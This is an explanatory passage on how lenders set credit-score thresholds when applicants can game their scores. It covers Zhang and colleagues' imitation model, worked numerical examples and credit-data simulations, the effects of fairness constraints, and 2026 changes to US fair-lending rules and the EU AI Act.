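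For one group, let F₁(t) and F₀(t) be the shares of its qualified and unqualified members who score below t without gaming. An unqualified person passes with probability 1 − F₀(t) if honest and 1 − F₁(t) after gaming, so the benefit of gaming is

D(t) = F₀(t) − F₁(t).

An unqualified member games if the cost is no more than the benefit, D(t). If H(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less, the share of unqualified members who game is H(D(t)). The benefit is close to zero at very low thresholds, where almost everyone passes honestly, and at very high ones, where almost nobody passes even after gaming. It peaks where the density of qualified members' scores, f₁, equals that of unqualified members' scores, f₀.

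Now let q be the group's qualified share, and write G for q × gain and L for (1 − q) × loss. A group is majority-qualified if G is larger than L. The lender's expected profit per applicant is

G × [1 − F₁(t)] − L × [1 − F₀(t) + D(t) × H(D(t))].

The final product is the extra share of unqualified people who get approved because of gaming. Let M be the rate at which the resulting loss, L × D × H(D), grows as D rises. If the lender raises the threshold by a small amount, three things change, each in proportion to that amount:

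1. It loses G × f₁(t) in profit from qualified people who no longer pass.
2. It saves L × f₀(t) on unqualified people who no longer pass honestly.
3. The benefit of gaming changes by f₀(t) − f₁(t), which changes the loss from gaming by M times as much.

At the best threshold these effects cancel out, which gives

f₁(t) / f₀(t) = (L − M) / (G − M).

A naive lender sets M to zero and uses L/G.

### Why the lender is stricter with some groups and more lenient with others

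Suppose a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, and 40 per cent of a group is qualified. L is then 0.6 and G is 0.4, so the naive lender sets its threshold where f₁/f₀ is 1.5. If M is 0.2, the anticipating lender needs a ratio of (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0.2), or 2. In the model, this ratio rises with the score, so the threshold goes up. If 60 per cent of the group is qualified, the same M lowers the required ratio from 0.67 to 0.5, and the threshold goes down.

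The lender can't screen out people who have gamed, because their scores look exactly like those of qualified people. It can only make gaming less worthwhile, by moving the threshold away from the score where the benefit of gaming peaks. For a majority-unqualified group, the naive threshold is already above that peak, so the lender loses least by raising it further. For a majority-qualified group, the naive threshold is below the peak, so the lender lowers it. More unqualified people then pass without gaming, which gives them less reason to game.

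Zhang and colleagues prove that the thresholds move in these directions as long as M doesn't fall as the benefit of gaming rises. Fewer people game in either case.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, by contrast, the anticipating lender's threshold is never below the naive threshold, because lowering it would add bad loans without any deterrent effect to offset them.

### Two groups that differ only in cost

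Suppose that scores in groups A and B are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for qualified members and −1 for unqualified members. In both groups 40 per cent are qualified, and gains equal losses. Gaming costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3 in A, the low-cost group, and between 0 and 4 in B, so most people in either group would never find gaming worthwhile.

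For these distributions f₁/f₀ equals e²ᵗ, so the naive threshold is ½ ln 1.5, or about 0.20, for both groups. With costs spread evenly up to c, M is 1.2 × D/c. Solving the lender's condition gives thresholds of about 0.43 for A and 0.34 for B.

| | Naive lender, A / B | Anticipating lender, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Share of unqualified members who game | 22.4% / 16.8% | 21.3% / 16.4% |
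| True positive rate | 78.7% / 78.7% | 71.4% / 74.5% |
| False positive rate, ungamed scores | 11.5% / 11.5% | 7.6% / 9.0% |
| False positive rate, after gaming | 26.5% / 22.8% | 21.2% / 19.7% |
| Approval rate, ungamed scores | 38.4% / 38.4% | 33.1% / 35.2% |
| Approval rate, after gaming | 47.4% / 45.2% | 41.3% / 41.6% |

The naive lender satisfies equal opportunity, but the anticipating lender does not. Qualified members of A are now less likely to get a loan than qualified members of B, only because unqualified members of A can game at lower cost. The two groups' approval rates after gaming have moved closer together, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would conclude that the lender had become fairer.

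The lender gains very little from the change. For every 1,000 applicants from A, the stricter threshold prevents about 32 wrong approvals but refuses about 29 more qualified people, so the net benefit is worth roughly three loans. Profit changes little near the most profitable threshold, so a lender could be somewhat less strict without losing much money.

### When the gap widens

Suppose one group is majority-qualified, the other is majority-unqualified, and the second is already behind under the naive lender. Zhang and colleagues show that the anticipating lender always widens the gap, whether they measure it by approval rates or by true positive rates on ungamed scores. The gap widens because this lender lowers the threshold for the group ahead and raises it for the group behind. The result holds regardless of which group can game more easily.

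For example, suppose two groups have the score distributions above and gaming costs between 0 and 3, but 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are qualified. The naive lender approves 89 per cent of qualified members in the first group and 79 per cent in the second. The lender that anticipates gaming approves 91 and 71 per cent, which widens the gap from about 10 percentage points to about 19.

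The effect can be much larger when gaming costs are low, because the best threshold then jumps as a group crosses the break-even point. If costs range from 0 to 1, and 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of another are qualified, the naive lender approves 85 per cent of qualified members in the first group and 84 per cent in the second. The anticipating lender approves 97 per cent and 50 per cent. Very lenient and very strict thresholds both deter gaming, and a tiny difference in repayment determines which is more profitable.

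### The credit-score simulations

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores, with gains equal to losses. In these data, 76 per cent of white borrowers, 80 per cent of Asian borrowers, 57 per cent of Hispanic borrowers and 34 per cent of Black borrowers were qualified, so Black borrowers were the only group with an unqualified majority. They drew the gaming costs from beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.83 for every group in one version, while in another it was 0.63 for Black borrowers and 0.83 for the rest.

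| Gap between white and Black borrowers | True positive rates | Approval rates, ungamed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naive lender | 0.136 | 0.449 |
| Anticipating lender, equal costs | 0.355 | 0.611 |
| Anticipating lender, gaming cheaper for Black borrowers | 0.556 | 0.680 |

The gaps between Black borrowers and the other two groups also widened. The gap in true positive rates between Black and Hispanic borrowers rose from 0.034 under the naive lender to 0.292 under the anticipating lender with equal costs.

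The approval rates behind these gaps can be calculated from the paper's fitted score curves for each group. The naive lender approves about 97 per cent of qualified white borrowers and 84 per cent of qualified Black borrowers. With equal gaming costs, the anticipating lender approves over 99 per cent and about 64 per cent, respectively. When Black borrowers have lower gaming costs, their rate falls to about 44 per cent. The gap widens mainly because the anticipating lender refuses more qualified Black borrowers.

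The lender's leniency towards white borrowers makes more sense once gaming is taken into account. Lowering their threshold from its naive level raises the share of unqualified white borrowers who pass honestly from about 7 to 31 per cent. But when borrowers can game, the lower threshold cuts the share who are approved from about 71 to 37 per cent, because far fewer find gaming worthwhile.

The size of the gaps depends heavily on the assumed costs. When the researchers spread costs evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the gap in true positive rates between white and Black borrowers was 0.743. It rose to 0.871 when costs for Black borrowers ran only from 0 to 0.5.

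A simple approximation explains these extreme figures. At a very high threshold, almost no unqualified person passes honestly, so the benefit of gaming is nearly equal to the true positive rate, T. With costs spread evenly up to c, and gains equal to losses, the lender's profit is about

q × T − (1 − q) × T² / c,

which is greatest at T = q × c / [2(1 − q)]. For Black borrowers q is 0.338, so T is about 26 per cent when c is 1 and 13 per cent when c is 0.5. Halving the cost of gaming halves a qualified person's chance of getting a loan.

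Whether a group counts as majority-qualified also depends on the cost of a default. Hardt, Price and Srebro's cutoff implies a cost ratio of about 4.6, at which a group would need a qualified share of 82 per cent. None of the four groups reaches that, so the theorem that guarantees a wider gap would no longer apply to any pair of them, and the outcome would depend on their gaming costs and scores.

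### When the gap narrows or reverses

If most members of each group are unqualified, a lender that anticipates gaming raises both groups' thresholds. The gap can shrink if the lender raises the threshold more for the group that was ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens if that group's cost of gaming is low enough, and that the group can even fall behind the other.

The following example uses the same normal score distributions. 45 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are qualified. B's costs always run from 0 to 4.

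| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive lender | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| Anticipating lender, A's costs between 0 and 4 | 79.9% | 74.5% |
| Anticipating lender, A's costs between 0 and 3 | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| Anticipating lender, A's costs between 0 and 2 | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Anticipating lender, A's costs between 0 and 1.5 | 61.4% | 74.5% |

With equal costs, the gap between the groups grows from about 3 points to 5. It almost disappears when A's costs range up to 2, but group A is far behind when they range up to only 1.5. The gap narrows only because the lender refuses more of A's qualified members, and B's qualified members gain nothing.

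In a similar case from the credit data, Zhang and colleagues compared Hispanic and Black borrowers for a lender that loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. For such a lender, a group is majority-qualified only if two-thirds of its members are qualified. Neither group meets that threshold, so lending to everyone in either would lose money. When the researchers lowered Hispanic borrowers' gaming costs and kept Black borrowers' fixed, the gap shrank and then reversed in favour of Black borrowers. Their poster summarises this as a lender mitigating unfairness by anticipating gaming.

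Whether the anticipating lender widens or narrows the gap depends on how gaming costs differ between the groups. The fitted score curves imply that the naive lender approves about 81 per cent of qualified Hispanic borrowers and 79 per cent of qualified Black borrowers. If the average gaming cost is 0.67 in both groups, the anticipating lender approves about 50 and 43 per cent, which is a wider gap. If the average for Hispanic borrowers falls to 0.59 while the average for Black borrowers stays at 0.67, both rates are about 43 per cent. This is close to equal opportunity, but the lender refuses more than half of the qualified borrowers in each group. If the Hispanic average falls further, to 0.50, the lender approves just over 35 per cent of qualified Hispanic borrowers, and the gap reverses.

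### Measuring the gaps after gaming

Unlike most recent papers, this one measures both kinds of gap on ungamed scores, as if nobody responded to the thresholds. In the imitation model, a group's approval rate after gaming is

q × [1 − F₁(t)] + (1 − q) × [1 − F₀(t) + D(t) × H(D(t))].

Without gaming, the rate would be lower by (1 − q) × D(t) × H(D(t)), and everyone in that difference is unqualified. Qualified people don't game, so the true positive rate remains 1 − F₁(t) and the equal-opportunity gaps stay the same.

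The parity gaps do change. Adding the missing term, again using the fitted curves, gives approximate gaps between white and Black borrowers.

| Gap in approval rates | Ungamed scores | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Naive lender, equal costs | 0.449 | 0.43 |
| Naive lender, gaming cheaper for Black borrowers | 0.449 | 0.10 |
| Anticipating lender, equal costs | 0.611 | 0.61 |
| Anticipating lender, gaming cheaper for Black borrowers | 0.680 | 0.68 |

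The correction can matter a great deal for the naive lender but hardly matters for the anticipating lender, which has deterred most of the gaming. When Black borrowers have lower gaming costs, about 94 per cent of the unqualified ones game, and the naive lender approves roughly 80 per cent of all Black applicants and 91 per cent of white ones. A lender that anticipates gaming approves about 17 per cent of Black applicants and 84 per cent of white ones. The effect of anticipation on demographic parity is therefore much larger when measured after gaming than in the published figures.

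Zhang and colleagues suggest that decision-makers could avoid policies that anticipate gaming when those policies make unfairness worse. In this case the lender would have a strong reason not to follow that advice. For every 100 Black applicants, the lender loses the profit from 24 repaid loans under the naive policy but earns the profit from about 13 under the anticipating policy. A lender that couldn't anticipate gaming might stop lending to the group. The naive policy also keeps the approval gap small largely by approving loans that borrowers wouldn't repay, which could leave them worse off.

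### Why cheap gaming can hurt the group that has it

Under the shared threshold that Hu and colleagues studied, the group with lower gaming costs has an advantage, and the lender's mistakes favour it. With group-specific thresholds, the lender can respond to each group's gaming, so the low-cost group faces a stricter threshold and its qualified members may be worse off.

In the imitation model's normal-score example, if the two groups are the same size and the lender must post one threshold for both, the most profitable threshold is about 0.38. The lender then approves 73.1 per cent of qualified members in each group, so equal opportunity holds. After gaming, overall approval rates are 42.6 per cent in A and 40.5 per cent in B, and the difference comes entirely from A's unqualified members. Using separate thresholds almost removes this difference but makes A's qualified members less likely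 than B's to get a loan.

Group-specific thresholds don't have this effect in every model. When applicants have a fixed reach, a stricter threshold makes qualified members of the low-cost group do more to pass, but the lender doesn't have to refuse them. In the imitation model, these qualified members cannot respond to a stricter threshold.

Raising a shared threshold to counter one group's gaming can exclude members of another group instead. In Bong's credit-building programme, the shared threshold that admits nobody the programme would harm is 0.90, the low-cost group's reach. Members of the high-cost group, whose reach is 0.35, need an ungamed score of at least 0.55 to get in, although the programme would benefit anyone above 0.

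So whether easy gaming harms a group's qualified members depends on whether they can game too. The imitation model assumes they can't, partly because applicants don't know their scores when they decide whether to game. That is reasonable for an exam they haven't taken, but borrowers can usually check their credit scores before applying, and a qualified borrower with a disappointing score has good reason to try to raise it. The model therefore fits identity fraud better than renting authorised-user status, which qualified borrowers can also do.

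The results differ in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, where qualified people can game too. Under its assumptions about scores and costs, the anticipating lender sets a higher threshold than the naive one, and more qualified people game to reach it. In the paper's credit-score simulations, where applicants could also improve their ability to repay, the lender instead lowered the threshold for groups with few qualified members. The imitation model predicts a higher threshold for such groups.

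*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* keeps the imitation model but adds a chance that the lender detects gaming and an option for unqualified applicants to try to become qualified. On the same credit data, the gap in true positive rates between white and Black borrowers is again 0.136 under the naive lender, but it falls to 0.055 when the lender anticipates gaming.

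## Do fairness constraints encourage or discourage gaming?

A lender that must satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity has to move its thresholds from their most profitable levels, which changes how worthwhile gaming is in each group. In the imitation model of Zhang and colleagues, an unqualified person can, at a cost, draw a new score from the qualified members' distribution. In this model, a constraint often encourages gaming in one group and discourages it in the other, but it can also encourage gaming in both groups or discourage it in both. The lender below anticipates gaming with and without the constraint, unless it is described as naive. A group's gaming share is the share of its unqualified members who game.

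### Gaming peaks at a middling threshold

In this model, gaming is rare at very low and very high thresholds and peaks in between. Without a constraint, the lender's threshold is below the peak for a group in which most people are qualified and above it for one in which most are not.

A constraint that moves a group's threshold slightly towards the peak encourages gaming, and one that moves it away discourages gaming. A large move towards the peak can also reduce gaming if it takes the threshold far enough past the peak. Each threshold has a counterpart on the other side of the peak at which gaming is equally worthwhile, so a group games more if its new threshold lies between the old one and that counterpart.

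This example uses the normally distributed scores from earlier, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. Gaming peaks at a threshold of 0. The example assumes that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, that gaming costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3 in both groups, and that 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are qualified. Equal opportunity then requires the same threshold for both groups, because their qualified members have the same distribution of scores. Demographic parity requires a lower threshold for B, because a smaller share of its members are qualified.

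| | Posted threshold, A / B | Share who game, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.86 / 0.43 | 17.5% / 21.3% |
| Equal opportunity, groups of equal size | −0.32 / −0.32 | 22.0% / 22.0% |
| Parity, groups of equal size | 0.00 / −1.05 | 22.8% / 15.3% |
| Equal opportunity, A is 90% of applicants | −0.75 / −0.75 | 18.7% / 18.7% |
| Parity, A is 90% of applicants | −0.76 / −1.68 | 18.5% / 8.2% |

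B's threshold starts at 0.43, so its counterpart is −0.43, and B games more if the shared threshold falls between the two and less if it falls outside them. When the groups are the same size, equal opportunity puts the shared threshold at −0.32, so B games more. When A makes up 90 per cent of applicants and B is otherwise unchanged, most of the lender's profit comes from A, so the shared threshold stays close to the one that suits A. It is then −0.75, and B games less.

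Demographic parity pushes group B's threshold past −0.43 in both cases. When the groups are the same size, equal opportunity therefore encourages B to game the score, while demographic parity discourages it.

### What Zhang and colleagues proved

The general results depend on how the lender's profit from a group changes with the threshold. As the threshold increases, profit usually rises to a single peak and then falls. If the cost of gaming is low enough, profit can have several peaks, because very lenient and very strict thresholds both deter gaming.

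| Theorem | Profit peaks | The two groups | Further conditions | Effect of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | One per group | One majority-qualified, one majority-unqualified | The majority-qualified group is large and repays at a high rate | Encourages the majority-qualified group, discourages the other |
| 6.3 | One per group | Both majority-qualified, or both majority-unqualified | One group is far enough from the break-even repayment rate | Encourages one group, discourages the other |
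| 6.4 | One per group | Both majority-qualified, or both majority-unqualified | One group is large and close to break-even, and the scores meet a further condition | Discourages both |
| 6.2 | Several in at least one group | One majority-qualified, one majority-unqualified | Both thresholds move in the same direction | Encourages one group, discourages the other |
| 6.2 | Several in at least one group | Both majority-qualified, or both majority-unqualified | Both thresholds move in the same direction | Encourages both, or encourages one and discourages the other |

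The example in which A makes up 90 per cent of applicants illustrates the first row. A's threshold rises slightly towards the peak, which encourages gaming in A. B's threshold falls past both the peak and its own counterpart, which discourages gaming in B.

If both groups are majority-qualified, both thresholds start below their peaks, and the constraint raises one and lowers the other. Lowering a threshold moves it away from its peak and discourages gaming. Raising a threshold encourages gaming unless the threshold passes its counterpart, which the theorem rules out when one group's repayment rate is high enough. If both groups are majority-unqualified, the effects of raising and lowering a threshold are reversed.

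**Equal opportunity can discourage gaming in both groups.** This happens in the following example, where the raised threshold goes past its counterpart. A makes up 80 per cent of applicants, and 52 per cent of its members are qualified, against 60 per cent in B. Scores predict repayment poorly in A, where qualified and unqualified members have means of 0.5 and −0.5, and well in B, where the means are 1.5 and −1.5. Costs again run from 0 to 3. Equal opportunity lowers A's threshold from −0.11 to −0.31 and raises B's from −0.26 to 0.69. The gaming share falls from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent in A and from 28.5 to 25.9 per cent in B. However, the share of B's qualified members whom the lender approves also falls, from 96 to 79 per cent, which is a large loss for them.

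Zhang and colleagues illustrate this case with a simulation in which gaming costs average 0.91. With those costs and the scores they assume, fewer than 3 in 100,000 unqualified members of the larger group would game, whatever the threshold, and at most 4.5 per cent of those in the smaller group would. The simulation confirms that a constraint can discourage gaming in both groups, but the larger group had almost no gaming to begin with.

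Gaming can lead a fairness constraint to move both groups' thresholds in the same direction. Without gaming, a constraint always makes the lender stricter with one group and more lenient with the other, because a lender that was stricter with both could earn more by relaxing both thresholds slightly while still satisfying the constraint. This argument fails if gaming creates several profit peaks, because relaxing a threshold can then reduce profit. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of thresholds moving together under equal opportunity, both with normally distributed scores and equal gains and losses.

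| | First example, A / B | Second example, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 30% / 70% | 50% / 50% |
| Qualified share | 40% / 60% | 65% / 60% |
| Average gaming cost | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
| Change in thresholds | Both fall | Both rise |
| Share who game, no constraint | 7.1% / 8.3% | 12.6% / 10.5% |
| Share who game, equal opportunity | 16.3% / 4.4% | 30.2% / 13.6% |

In the first example, the lender would prefer a high threshold for A and a low one for B. But for A, a very low threshold is more profitable than a moderate one because it deters some gaming. So when the lender has to use one threshold for both groups, it sets it lower than the one it would choose for B alone. B games less, but the share of gamers among A's unqualified members more than doubles. In the second example, the shared threshold is higher than the one the lender would choose for either group alone,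 and both groups game more.

The share of all applicants who game rises from about 3.6 to 4.2 per cent in the first example and from 4.3 to 8.0 per cent in the second. The low-cost group accounts for most of the increase in both. Both examples are constructed, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real groups would meet the conditions.

### When parity discourages both groups and equal opportunity can't

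The theorems above apply to both metrics, but Proposition D.3 describes a special case in which the metrics differ. Qualified people have the same scores in both groups, as do unqualified people, but most of one group is qualified and most of the other is not. In this case, demographic parity sometimes discourages gaming in both groups at once, while equal opportunity never does, whatever the gaming costs.

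The proof for equal opportunity is short.

1. Both groups must have the same threshold, and gaming peaks at the same score in both.
2. To discourage both groups, the shared threshold would have to be further from the peak than either group's own threshold.
3. The majority-qualified group's own threshold is below the peak and the other group's is above it. A shared threshold that far below the peak would be too lenient for both groups, and one that far above it would be too strict for both.
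4. In either case, the lender could earn more from both groups by moving the threshold back towards the peak, so it would never choose such a threshold.

Under demographic parity, the groups' thresholds can differ and cross over. The lender can raise the majority-qualified group's threshold from below the peak to far above it, and do the opposite for the other group.

This happens only if the score separates qualified from unqualified people well. Suppose the means are 2 and −2, costs run from 0 to 6, the groups are the same size, and 52 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B are qualified. Parity moves A's threshold from −0.03 to 1.05 and B's from 0.44 to −1.12. The gaming share falls from 15.9 to 13.8 per cent in A and from 15.6 to 13.5 per cent in B. Under equal opportunity, both shares are about 15.9 per cent.

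A fairness constraint can reduce gaming and still increase some of the lender's mistakes. Under parity, the lender in this example refuses 17 per cent of A's qualified members, up from 2 per cent. It also approves 30 per cent of B's unqualified members, up from 15 per cent, because most of those it approves now pass without gaming. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their findings could help decision-makers avoid fairness constraints that encourage gaming. The gaming share alone is a poor basis for choosing a constraint, because it leaves out qualified people who are refused and unqualified people who pass without gaming.

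### Gaming in the credit-score simulations

Zhang and colleagues also compared gaming with and without each constraint on the 2003 credit scores, taking two racial groups at a time. They tried a wide range of beta distributions for the gaming costs, at first using the same distribution for both groups. The lender lost as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan.

In general, a constraint encouraged gaming in one group and discouraged it in the other. There were two notable exceptions:

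- For Black and Hispanic borrowers, parity could encourage both groups. This happened when costs averaged about 0.94, which is so high that few people would game in the first place.
- For white and Asian borrowers, the metrics could pull in opposite directions, with one encouraging a group to game and the other discouraging it.

A lender that switches between demographic parity and equal opportunity may therefore change whether the constraint encourages or discourages gaming, even if the two groups and their costs of gaming stay the same.

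Another set of simulations spread each group's costs evenly from 0 to a maximum, and varied that maximum between 0.2 and 2 separately for each group. When the groups' costs differed widely, the constraints encouraged gaming in the low-cost group and discouraged it in the high-cost group.

The lender's response to low gaming costs explains this pattern. Without a constraint, the lender moves the low-cost group's threshold far from the peak, while the high-cost group's stays closer. A constraint pulls the two thresholds together, which moves the low-cost group's back towards the peak and the high-cost group's away from it.

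Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and 40 per cent of each is qualified. Scores average 1 for qualified applicants and −1 for unqualified ones, and gaming costs run from 0 to 1.5 in A and from 0 to 4 in B. Because the groups differ only in cost, demographic parity and equal opportunity both require the same threshold for both groups.

| | No constraint, A / B | Either constraint, A / B |
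|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold | 1.04 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Share who game | 30.9% / 16.4% | 39.3% / 14.7% |
| True positive rate | 49% / 75% | 64% / 64% |

The constraint encourages gaming in A, but it also undoes much of the harm done to A's qualified members, who can't game in this model, when the lender anticipated gaming. Preventing the extra gaming would mean continuing to refuse half of these qualified members.

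The example also shows a weakness in how the model treats parity. Zhang and colleagues impose parity on ungamed scores, and by that measure the lender approves 29 per cent of each group. Once people game, it approves 43 per cent of A and 34 per cent of B. Their parity results therefore apply to a lender that equalises approval rates as if nobody gamed but allows for gaming when it calculates its profit. A lender that had to equalise its actual approval rates would choose different thresholds, and parity could then affect gaming differently. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because gaming doesn't change true positive rates in the imitation model.

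### Can a fairness constraint make a naive lender richer?

A constraint can't increase the profit of a lender that knows how people will respond, because that lender could have chosen the same thresholds voluntarily. It may increase the profit of a naive lender, whose thresholds are closer than an anticipating lender's to the level at which gaming peaks. The constraint may push the naive lender's thresholds away from that level, unintentionally deterring gaming.

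Theorem 6.1 gives three situations in which this can raise the lender's profit from both groups. The disadvantaged group here is the one with the lower approval rate under demographic parity, or the lower true positive rate under equal opportunity.

- The disadvantaged group is majority-qualified and the other group is majority-unqualified.
- Both groups are majority-qualified, and the advantaged one is close to break-even.
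- Both groups are majority-unqualified, and the disadvantaged one is close to break-even.

In the first situation, the constraint moves both groups' thresholds away from their peaks. It raises the advantaged group's threshold, which is already above its peak, and lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold, which is already below its peak. In the other two situations, the group close to break-even starts with its threshold almost at its peak, so the constraint moves the threshold past the peak and away from it.

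The theorem also requires losses from gaming to be very sensitive to the threshold. When gaming costs are spread evenly from zero, this condition holds only if more than half of each group's unqualified members still game the score under the constraint, a level of fraud that a lender would probably notice.

Zhang and colleagues found small gains when they simulated the first two situations with white and Asian borrowers and equal opportunity.

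| Profit per applicant | Without the constraint | With equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers, one group on each side of break-even | −0.190 | −0.189 |
| Asian borrowers, one group on each side of break-even | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| White borrowers, both groups majority-qualified | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| Asian borrowers, both groups majority-qualified | 0.181 | 0.201 |

The largest gain, from 0.181 to 0.201, is about 11 per cent. But these data have about 17 white borrowers for every Asian borrower, so the lender's total profit rises by only about half a per cent. In the other simulation, the lender loses money on white borrowers with or without the constraint, and the constraint reduces its overall loss by less than 1 per cent. It would do far better to stop lending to them. On their poster, Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as higher profits from a fair policy, which is accurate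 but leaves out how little the lender gains. The lender would gain more from learning about the gaming than from adopting the constraint.

### What if qualified applicants can game too?

Qualified people never game in the imitation model, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have reason to, and that gaming may only partly improve a score. They suggest adding a series of progressively better score distributions, each with its own cost, but leave this to later work.

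*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* instead lets everyone pay for a random rise in their own score. The paper assumes that a fairness constraint raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one, as it usually does. Under further conditions on scores and costs, it proves the following effects on approvals gained through gaming:

| | Unqualified members | Qualified members |
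|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | Fewer | More |
| Disadvantaged group | More | Fewer |

In the earlier fixed-reach example, scores run evenly from 0 to 1, people at 0.5 or above are qualified, and group A has a reach of 0.20. At a threshold of 0.70, the people who game start between 0.50 and 0.70, and all of them are qualified. At a threshold of 0.60, they start between 0.40 and 0.60, and only half of them are qualified. The same number of people game at both thresholds, but at the lower one, qualified people between 0.60 and 0.70 no longer need to game, and unqualified people between 0.40 and 0.50 now can.

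More gaming is therefore not always bad for the lender. When a qualified applicant gets a loan by gaming the score, the lender avoids wrongly refusing them, although the applicant bears the cost of gaming. In the disadvantaged group, a fairness constraint spares some qualified people that cost but also lets more unqualified people get loans. The imitation model captures only the increase in loans to unqualified people.

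The paper's experiment used the 2003 credit scores of white and Black borrowers, and assumed that both groups faced the same gaming costs and that borrowers could not improve their ability to repay. When the lender anticipated gaming, both demographic parity and equal opportunity increased gaming by unqualified Black borrowers. Without a constraint, the lender set the threshold for Black borrowers high enough to suppress gaming. Each constraint lowered that threshold to a score that unqualified borrowers could reach by gaming.

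When the lender was naive, both constraints reduced gaming by unqualified Black borrowers. Many of them were already gaming to pass the naive lender's lower threshold, and after the constraint lowered it further, some could pass without gaming. The paper's theorem instead predicts an increase in gaming for both kinds of lender, but it assumes symmetric score distributions, which real credit scores don't have.

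So with the same two groups, data and metric, a fairness constraint can either encourage or discourage gaming, depending on whether the lender anticipates it. The paper's simulations keep costs equal across groups, so they don't test the finding that constraints encourage gaming by the low-cost group in particular.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites the result that fairness constraints can change incentives to game more for some groups than for others, but it models behaviour that changes whether people are qualified rather than pure gaming. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* also lets people become qualified. It describes situations in which a lender can reduce both gaming and the gap between groups by adjusting its own objective for each group, without imposing a fairness constraint.

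## What happens when the lender may not use group membership?

American lenders may not set separate credit thresholds by race or sex, so they have to apply one rule to everyone. A lender can adjust that rule to narrow the gap between groups, but Estornell and colleagues proved that the adjustment can widen the gap instead when applicants game their scores.

### What US law allows

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the act through Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary allows a credit-scoring system to use age, provided age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but no other protected characteristic. A lender that posted a threshold of 0.70 for one race and 0.60 for another would be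 engaging in disparate treatment, which the act forbids, because it would refuse people it would have approved had they belonged to the other race.

A shared threshold treats everyone alike, but it may still refuse qualified members of one group more often, for example because gaming costs them more. Since 1977, Regulation B had allowed disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral practices that have unequal effects and no legitimate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, reversed this position. The regulation now states that the act does not provide for an "effects test". A neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

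The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents point to the congressional reports on the 1976 version of the act, which endorsed looking at effects. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's law firm guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, calls it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

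The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

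Disparate impact still matters under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many mortgages, and under some state laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), the change should therefore matter most for credit cards, personal loans and most car finance.

Lenders used to have one way to take group membership into account, the special purpose credit programme. Such a programme could require participants to share a characteristic such as race if they would otherwise probably have been refused credit or offered worse terms. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in these programmes. Volkova (2026), in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, reported that seven agencies had also withdrawn guidance encouraging such programmes.

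### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, set 2 December 2027 as the date when the duties for these systems begin to apply. A system already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an older scoring model without meeting the new requirements.

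Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. The amended act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. Lenders that use a system built by someone else may also process such data, under the same safeguards.

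This would let a European lender measure a gap that gaming had caused. But even where the act permits using ethnicity to detect and correct bias, discrimination law still determines whether the lender may use it to decide whom to approve. The act also doesn't specify whether to use demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds.

### Thresholds set by neighbourhood

A lender could instead vary its threshold by a characteristic that is related to group membership but isn't protected. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested separate thresholds for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods and for all others. This substantially narrowed the gap in true positive rates between the two kinds of neighbourhood, but the lender also approved more people who later defaulted. The trade-off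 improved when the lender also adopted a more sophisticated prediction model. The paper compares neighbourhoods, not races, and doesn't model gaming.

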